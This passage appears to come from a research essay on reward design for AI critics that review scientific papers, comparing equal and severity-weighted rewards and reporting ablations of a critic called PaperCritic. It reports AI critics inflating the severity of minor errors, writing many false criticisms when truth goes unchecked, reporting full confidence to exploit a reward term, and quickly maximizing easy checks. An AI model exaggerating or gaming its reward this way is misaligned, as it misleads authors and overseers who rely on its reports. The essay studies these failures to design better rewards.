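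But although being easy to check is a reason to trust the verdict that an error is real, it doesn't determine how much the error is worth. A developer can use a program to confirm an error and still give little reward for finding it. Equal reward also requires a judgment about worth, since someone has to decide whether a misspelt name or a wrong page number counts as an error at all.

Severity, by contrast, is a judgement, and experts disagree about it. Kim and colleagues found much less agreement on significance than on correctness. The gap was smaller when Ryu and colleagues had three experts grade 226 review points. The average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.56 for severity and 0.64 for soundness. A supporter of equal reward can argue that a critic shouldn't learn from grades this uncertain.

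The reply is that equal reward is also a severity grade, and a much worse one. It treats every slip as material, which amounts to an upgrade rate of 100%, compared with 8% for GPT-5. In the invented example, GPT-5's grading mistakes make sweeping and digging almost equally rewarding, whereas equal reward favours sweeping by four to one.

Another argument is that slips can point to deeper faults. The evidence for this is weak, since the larger studies of inconsistencies and data sharing did not confirm the early result. A critic that follows a slip to a material error also earns the full point for that error under any of the rules, so it already has a reason to follow up promising slips. But that incentive doesn't help when the deeper fault is in data the critic can't see, and a journal editor who could ask for the data would still want to know about the slip.

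The best argument for rewarding critics who find slips is that readers reuse wrong numbers. A standard error in a column labelled "standard deviation" may leave a paper's own claims intact but ruin its entry in a meta-analysis. This justifies a larger reward for finding errors in numbers that other researchers are likely to reuse, such as means, standard deviations and effect sizes, but not an equal reward for a misprinted age comparison and a misprinted headline result. A developer could include likely damage to later papers when grading an error's severity.

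Equal reward can also hide a change for the worse, because gains of one kind cancel losses of another. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *ReCrit* about a related task, in which a model answers a science question, receives criticism and decides whether to change its answer. If only the final answer counts, correcting a wrong answer earns the same as keeping a right one. Instead, they give 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and deduct 1.0 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. In their tests, rewarding the final answer alone brought little improvement. Their task is easier to grade than a review, though, because each question has a known answer and nobody has to judge severity.

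### Why slips should still earn something

Giving no reward for slips has drawbacks, although the threshold rule looks attractive in the table. Many papers have no material error that a critic can find, so every list about them gets zero reward and the critic learns nothing from them. Even if a paper has one material error and the critic writes six lists, each with a 10% chance of including it, all six will miss it 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

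A critic that learns to leave out slips will also leave out material errors that look like slips. The recall misprint in the walking paper is two swapped digits, and whether it matters can depend on which number is wrong.

Some developers might go further and penalize slips. Ryu and colleagues tried a rule that scores each review point separately, giving up to one point for a sound and substantive point and deducting 0.25 for a sound but unsubstantive one. If material errors earn a full point, this rule works well with GPT-5's mistakes in the invented example, where sweeping scores −0.91 and digging scores 0.17. But a critic that found six slips would score best by reporting none of them, and the authors wouldn't learn about errors they could have fixed in minutes.

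A cap avoids this, since a critic that has reached the limit loses nothing by listing more slips, as long as they are real. Arslan's rule of rewarding each type of error only once would also help when one bad habit produces 15 flags in a paper. The critic could also put slips in a separate list, which a program would check, and earn a small fixed reward if the list is accurate. The authors would still get the corrections, and the main list would contain only errors that threaten a claim.

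### Exaggerated severity

Graded reward gives the critic a reason to make errors sound worse than they are. For the age misprint in the walking paper, an honest critic would report that .715 should be .751 and that nothing else changes. An exaggerating critic could write that the paper misreports its only evidence that the groups were comparable, and that this casts doubt on the whole experiment. A check for false alarms would pass both reports because the misprint is real, but a judge that reads the second might call the error material.

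AI critics already overstate severity without being trained to. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) tested four public AI review systems in six configurations on 48 machine-learning papers, half of them accepted at conferences. The systems marked between 10% and 55% of their concerns about the accepted papers as decisive, meaning serious enough to block acceptance. One system marked 49% of its concerns as decisive on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones, so its grades barely depended on whether a paper had been accepted. In one case, a human reviewer noted that a measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate concern that the authors later resolved. The AI system wrote that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure" and treated this as fatal.

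Jin counts every decisive mark on an accepted paper as a mistake, because the conference found nothing that blocked acceptance. But the conference may have overlooked serious flaws in some of those papers. For most of the systems, another model inferred the severity from the wording, so the percentages are approximate. It is harder to explain the lack of difference between accepted and rejected papers by these limitations.

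A long list of concerns can make exaggeration look milder than it is. The system with the lowest rate marked only 10% of its concerns as decisive, but the figure was 28% among its three most severe concerns per paper, which an author with limited time reads first.

### Keeping the critic honest about severity

One remedy is to make the critic state how likely it is that each error is material, and to score that estimate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for confidence in answers. Their model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and its reward is

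g − (q − g)²,

where g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when q equals the true probability. They prove that this reward favours both accurate answers and honest probabilities. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary training.

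For a critic, g could be 1 if the judge calls an error material and 0 if it calls it a slip. If an error has a 20% chance of being graded material, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 20% and 0.65 for stating 90%. A critic that states the true probability p earns p² on average, so six slips with a 7.9% chance each earn 6 × 0.079² = 0.04. Digging earns 0.079² + 0.5 × 0.721² = 0.27, which is clearly more, whereas the two options nearly tie under the threshold rule.

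This works only while the critic can't predict which slips the judge will upgrade. If it learns to predict the judge perfectly, the rewards return to 0.47 and 0.44. The Brier score trains the critic to report its true estimate of what the judge will decide, but the judge can be wrong, so audits are still necessary. Damani and colleagues tested confidence in answers, not estimates of severity, and the method might work less well where experts disagree.

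A reward formula can encourage overconfidence even if it penalizes confident errors. *SEVA* (2026), a system that checks whether sources support statements, adds 0.15 × confidence to the reward for a right verdict and subtracts 0.10 × confidence for a wrong one. If p is the probability that the verdict is right, the average gain is confidence × (0.25p − 0.10), which is positive whenever p is above 40%. The model therefore maximizes this term by reporting full confidence even in a verdict that is only 41% likely to be right. The system's developers attribute a small but systematic bias that remained in its verdicts to this term.

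Developers can also require the critic to name the claim that an error affects. The critic that exaggerated the age misprint would have to explain how changing .715 to .751 weakens the claim that walking improves recall. But naming a claim is too easy to be the only requirement. In Ryu and colleagues' data, where a model matched each review point to a claim, 94.6% of the sound points had a clear link to a main claim, but only 49.2% posed at least a moderate risk to one. The critic should also have to give the corrected result and say whether the claim would still hold, which a judge can check.

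Ranking is harder to inflate than grading, because the critic can't put every error first. *PRISM* divides each flaw's weight by log₂(position + 1), where position is the flaw's place in the review, then divides the total by the highest total the same flaws could get in any order. A review that lists four flaws in the order minor, critical, minor, critical scores 3.62 out of a possible 4.19, or 0.86. But a list of six minor flaws would get a perfect score in any order, so this measure must be paired with one that rewards finding critical flaws.

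A further safeguard is to judge separately whether an error is real and how severe it is. Ryu and colleagues use one model for each question and tell the severity model to assume that the critic's facts are right. The two scores then have to be multiplied, because adding them would reward a critic for serious but false claims. For example, a critic might wrongly claim that t(28) must be an error because thirty students took part. The severity model, assuming this is true, could reasonably call the error serious, but the critic would still earn nothing because the score for truth is zero.

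Their instructions for judging truth also catch some exaggeration. A point counts as unsound if it jumps from a correct observation to a sweeping conclusion that doesn't follow, or if the critic says a paper has "no evidence" when it has some. Suppose reporting a slip honestly earns 0.05, while exaggerating it would persuade the judge 30% of the time and earn 1 when it does. If a failed exaggeration carries no penalty, exaggerating earns 0.30 on average. If it is penalized as a false alarm, honest reporting earns more on average once the penalty is above 0.36.

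Penalties can also teach evasion. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and penalises worse mistakes more heavily. It also penalises phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" beyond an allowed amount, because a model can avoid explicit errors by being vague. A critic could similarly write that a result "may be inconsistent" without committing to a claim. Having the critic state a probability is better than either allowing vague wording or banning it, because the critic can then express doubt and still be scored on it.

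Separate scores also let a developer decide how far to trust each judge. *ExecuCritic* multiplies its critic's contribution to the training signal by the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the results of real tests on the same group of programs. When the two disagree, the contribution falls to zero or changes sign. For papers, recalculated results could replace the tests. A developer could recalculate the results affected by a sample of errors, measure how well the severity judge predicted which claims would fail, and give its grades more weight where it predicted well. This method would not cover flaws such as a missing control group, which leave nothing to recalculate.

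## What happened when critics were trained with a severity term

PaperCritic comes closest to a practical test of the threshold rule. Ryu and colleagues trained this model with a reward that counts a criticism only if it is true and serious, then retrained it without parts of that reward. The model has four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), yet it scored higher than much larger commercial models on the team's test.

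### How the team graded each point

The team first asked seven AI researchers to rate review points and explain their ratings. All the highly rated points had correct premises and raised a serious concern about a main claim, and none of the low-rated points did both. The team turned these criteria into three scales by splitting seriousness into how closely a point concerns a main claim and how much damage it does.

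| Score | Soundness | Link to a main claim | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A premise is false | Unrelated | Cosmetic |
| 1 | A premise can't be settled | Peripheral | Weakens the evidence, but more support would probably fix it |
| 2 | Every premise is true | Concerns an important premise or supporting evidence | Moderate to significant risk that the central evidence fails |
| 3 | – | Challenges the claim directly | The main conclusion is unlikely to hold |

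A point counts only if it scores 2 for soundness and at least 2 on each of the other scales, and a fatal flaw adds no more to the critic's reward than a moderate one. The recall misprint in the walking paper would count, but the age misprint would not, because its severity score is too low.

The data came from 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. The team used 889 for training and 100 for testing. Human reviewers wrote 62.4% of the review points and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 graded all the points.

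| Grade | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 6,286 | 27.1% |
| Sound but not substantive | 6,483 | 27.9% |
| Not sound | 10,446 | 45.0% |

If the reward had depended only on whether a point was sound, minor points would have earned slightly more of it in total than serious ones. The imbalance is probably larger in ordinary reviews, because the team had already removed comments purely about wording, formatting or missing references.

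GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the sound and substantive points, while people wrote 81.1% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.2 may have written better points, since it was instructed to focus on the paper's main contributions, but GPT-5.4 may also be biased toward points from a closely related model.

### From grades to a reward

The team first trained PaperCritic to imitate points that were sound and substantive, then used reinforcement learning with smaller models as graders. One grader, which the team had trained to copy GPT-5.4's verdicts, judged soundness. A larger one graded each point's link to a claim and its severity, and checked whether the point matched a known serious fault. The reward for the whole review was its F1 score.

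Suppose a paper has six known serious faults, and a review makes eight points. Four pass, and they match three of the known faults, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Adding a slip as a ninth point would lower F1 to 0.47, while adding a fourth known fault instead would raise it to 0.61. The sweeping critic from the earlier example, which reports only slips, would score zero if the judge made no mistakes.

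GPT-5.4's severity grades correlated with an expert's at 0.563 on average, almost the same as the 0.557 between two experts. The smaller models added further errors. The severity judge's grades correlated with GPT-5.4's at about 0.60, averaged over severity and the link to a claim. If the judge's errors were independent of GPT-5.4's, the judge's grades would correlate with an expert's at only about 0.34.

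The small models were worse at judging whether a criticism was sound than how severe it was. The model that reached 0.60 on severity reached only 0.24 on soundness, and the judge trained specifically for soundness reached only 0.41. Experts, by contrast, agreed more about soundness than about severity. Perhaps a model can often guess how damaging a criticism would be from its text, but has to read the paper carefully to check the criticism's premises.

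### Results on new papers

The results below are for the 100 test papers. F1 in the table is the average of each paper's F1, so it doesn't equal the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| PaperCritic after imitation only | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
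| The base model before any training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |

Claude Opus 5 found nearly three quarters of the known faults, many more than PaperCritic did, but a larger share of its criticisms were wrong or minor. An author who wants to hear about every serious fault and doesn't mind discarding bad criticisms might prefer it. PaperCritic's lead in F1 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is 0.3 to 11.8 points over Claude Opus 5 and −0.8 to 12.6 points over DeepSeek's model, which includes zero.

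These scores depend heavily on model graders. GPT-5.4 labelled the training data, supplied the verdicts that the soundness judge copied, and graded the test, so PaperCritic may partly have learned GPT-5.4's preferences. When Ryu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade the test instead, PaperCritic scored 44.4 and the other two scored 33.3 and 33.1, so its lead doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 grading the test. But the list of known faults stayed the same, and it came from a pool of points written mostly by GPT-5.2.

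There is little human evidence. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with a review by DeepSeek's model, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the two were equally good, PaperCritic would win at least five of seven comparisons 23% of the time. The experts also picked the five best points from each pair of reviews, and 19 of the 35 were PaperCritic's.

The training carried over to other fields. On PeerReview Bench, a test that Kim and colleagues built from reviews of *Nature*-family papers and that also rewards severity, F1 rose from 22.7 for the base model to 58.7 after training. GPT-5.4 was again the grader.

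### Removing severity, and removing truth

To find out what each part of the reward contributed, the team trained more critics, each with one part of the reward removed. The team tested all the critics in the same way, still counting only points that were both sound and substantive.

| Reward in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No grade for severity or link to a claim | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
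| No grade for soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

Removing the soundness grade lowered F1 by 27.5 points, three times the loss from removing the severity grades. Without the soundness grade, PaperCritic still found about half of the known faults, but only about one in eight of its criticisms passed. A critic rewarded for alarming criticisms, true or not, will evidently make many false ones. A trainer who can afford only one good judge should therefore use it to check whether criticisms are true.

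The severity grades still made a considerable difference. Without them, recall fell by 16 points. The test papers had about six known serious faults each, so PaperCritic missed roughly one more per paper.

Training without severity grades still steered the critic toward serious faults. Its instructions asked for points that put a main claim at risk, it had begun by imitating serious points, and the recall part of its reward counted only serious faults. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of also grading severity in the precision part. Removing severity everywhere might have done more harm. To test equal reward properly, the team would also have had to add the slight but sound points to the list of known faults.

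The rise in precision, from 47.4 to 52.8, is harder to understand, and Ryu and colleagues don't explain it. Slight points no longer lowered the reward, so we would expect PaperCritic to write more of them and do worse on a test that counts them as failures. The critic may have written fewer points overall. The full version wrote about eight per paper, of which nearly four passed. If this version wrote five, between two and three would pass at the higher precision, which would also fit its lower recall. The critic may also have made the same safe criticism several times, because repetition doesn't lower precision. The team doesn't report how many points this version wrote, and it trained each version only once, so chance may also have played a part.

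The quality of the soundness judge mattered almost as much as having one. With an untrained judge whose verdicts had no useful correlation with GPT-5.4's, F1 was 19.7, barely better than with no soundness grade. The team did not test a worse severity judge, so we don't know how accurate severity grades need to be.

### Habits that the reward encouraged

Reinforcement learning also changed how PaperCritic writes. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its points after the imitation stage and in 71.9% of them after reinforcement learning. "But it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% to 41.9%. Points with these phrases were more often sound than points without them, possibly because a request for evidence contains fewer factual claims that could be wrong. GPT-5.4's instructions for labelling the data included a warning that a polite question can still contain a false premise, but the shorter instructions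 for the soundness judge in training left this out.

A third habit, complaining about inconsistent notation or equations, made the reviews worse. These complaints grew from 0.3% to 9.5% of points, although they were sound 25 percentage points less often than other points. In one, PaperCritic proposed a correction identical to the original equation. Excluding slips from the reward therefore didn't stop the critic from reporting supposed inconsistencies, perhaps because the soundness judge accepted too many of them.

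The team also tried the point-by-point rule that deducts 0.25 for a true but minor criticism. PaperCritic wrote one criticism at a time. A true, serious criticism earned 1 if it matched a known fault that PaperCritic had not yet mentioned, and 0.1 otherwise. An unsound or repeated criticism lost 1.

F1 was 37.1, compared with 45.1 for the reward that scores whole reviews. This is weak evidence against finer grades, because the team also changed how the critic writes a review and added a reward for stopping at the right time.

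### Critics trained without a separate severity grade

The trade-off between finding serious faults and listing small ones appeared early in the training of critics. In 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code. According to AIwire (2024), trainers inserted mistakes into code written by ChatGPT, wrote feedback on those mistakes, and compared several critiques of the same code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that, on naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT raised fewer "nitpicks" and invented fewer problems.

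Severity affected CriticGPT's training only through the trainers' overall preferences. The trainers agreed much more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks, so their preferences were probably noisier about severity than about catching bugs.

After training, OpenAI adjusted the trade-off by searching through 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) gives the score for choosing among them:

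reward model's score + bonus × number of highlighted problems.

Suppose one critique highlights two problems and the reward model scores it 1.0, while another highlights six and scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per problem, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.0, but with a bonus of 0.2, the long one wins by 1.6 to 1.4. The bonus is the same for a fatal bug and a nitpick, so only the reward model's score discourages nitpicks. A larger bonus therefore produces critiques that catch more bugs but also include more trivial and invented problems.

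Later critics of scientific papers used other substitutes for severity. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its critic for giving a paper nearly the same rating as human reviewers did, for including the required parts of a review, and for writing a review that a judge model preferred to a reference review. A rating partly reflects severity, since papers with fatal flaws tend to get low marks, but a critic can predict a low mark without finding the flaw. Training with only the first two rewards made the reviews no better than they were before reinforcement learning.

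In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built a critic that decides which section to read next and logs claims, questions and evidence. Its reward covers valid actions, completeness, technical depth, references to specific parts of the paper, and agreement with human ratings. On papers with planted reasoning errors, it found 27% of the errors, while a version of ReviewRL that the team rebuilt on the same base model found 17%. Fang and colleagues say the two critics shared reward functions and training stages, so they credit ProReviewer's design for most of its advantage. Critics with different rewards usually differ in design too, so it is risky to attribute a gap between them to the rewards alone.

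Some of the errors ProReviewer missed were in its log but not in its final review. A severity grade might help with these, because the critic had already found them and only failed to prioritize them.

In a better-controlled comparison, PaperCritic trained the same base model on the same papers with two older kinds of reward, one for similarity to a reference review and one for a judge's preference. Both versions had an F1 of 23.7, far below PaperCritic's 45.1. But these rewards also partly reflected severity, since the reference reviews contained only serious points and the judge's instructions mentioned substantiveness. The gap is therefore better evidence for grading each point separately than for grading severity.

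### Equal and unequal weights in other training

Trainers already use unequal weights when they grade answers with a rubric, a checklist written for each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as

(weight of good items present + weight of bad items avoided) / total weight.

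*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, is stricter about pitfalls. Any confirmed pitfall cancels all other credit.

An invented rubric for reviews of the walking paper shows how much these choices matter. It gives a weight of 5 to reporting the recall misprint, 1 to reporting the age misprint, and 2 to avoiding the false complaint about t(28). The last column leaves out the separate reward that *V-Rubrics* adds for a correct final answer.

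| The review reports | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights, pitfall cancels credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The age misprint | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| The recall misprint | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Both misprints | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both misprints and the false complaint | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under the strictest rule, one false alarm cancels the reward for finding a material error, so the critic would learn to leave out anything doubtful. A rubric also requires someone to list a paper's faults in advance, which is feasible for papers with planted or admitted errors.

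To test whether weighting errors unequally makes a better critic, a developer would have to train the same critic twice and change only the error weights. None of the teams that built the critics above did this. Fang and colleagues compared equal and unequal weights, and the unequal ones raised average review quality from 0.52 to 0.57, but those weights applied to parts of the reward, such as technical depth and agreement with ratings, rather than to errors.

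*ReCrit* is a closer comparison, although Xu and colleagues trained a model to respond to criticism rather than write it. Its reward distinguishes four outcomes of criticism. The table shows averages over three science tests, as percentages of all questions.

| Reward | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| Four outcomes scored separately | 7.54 | 3.33 | 4.21 |
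| Four outcomes with tuned weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 5.10 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the outcomes separately. Tuning the weights added 0.9 points, mainly because the model abandoned fewer right answers. The penalty for staying wrong worked best when it was small. Raising it from zero to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.48% to 5.09%, but at 0.4 the model made far fewer corrections and abandoned more right answers. A small weight for slips might also work better for a critic than zero or a large one, but this experiment can't establish that.

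### Programmed checks as a reward

None of these critics was trained with a program that recalculates reported statistics, as statcheck does. The nearest equivalent is a citation check in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a critic that searches a database of papers while it writes. The critic's reward combines similarity to a human review with programmed checks on the format, the number of searches and the references. The critic loses a point if its review cites even one paper it did not retrieve.

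The critic quickly learned to satisfy the programmed checks. The scores for format and searching reached or came very close to their maximum within the first 100 training steps, and the score for consistent citations rose from −0.93 to 0.82. Similarity to human reviews improved more slowly and was still rising late in training. This fits Verma's observation that a model first increases whichever part of its reward is easiest to increase.

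Human judges saw a much smaller change. They preferred the trained critic's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, up from 80% for the same model before training. Su and colleagues report every win rate as a multiple of five percentage points, so each model may have had as few as 20 comparisons, and the improvement would then be a single comparison. A critic trained on p-value checks could similarly become very good at reporting misprints without getting better at finding the errors that matter.

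A trainer could combine such a check with a severity grade. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates rubric items that a program can verify from those that need a model's judgement, and gives each item its own weight. For the recall misprint, a program could confirm that .01 should be .10, and a judge model could decide whether the abstract's claim still holds. The first item could have a small weight and the second a large one.
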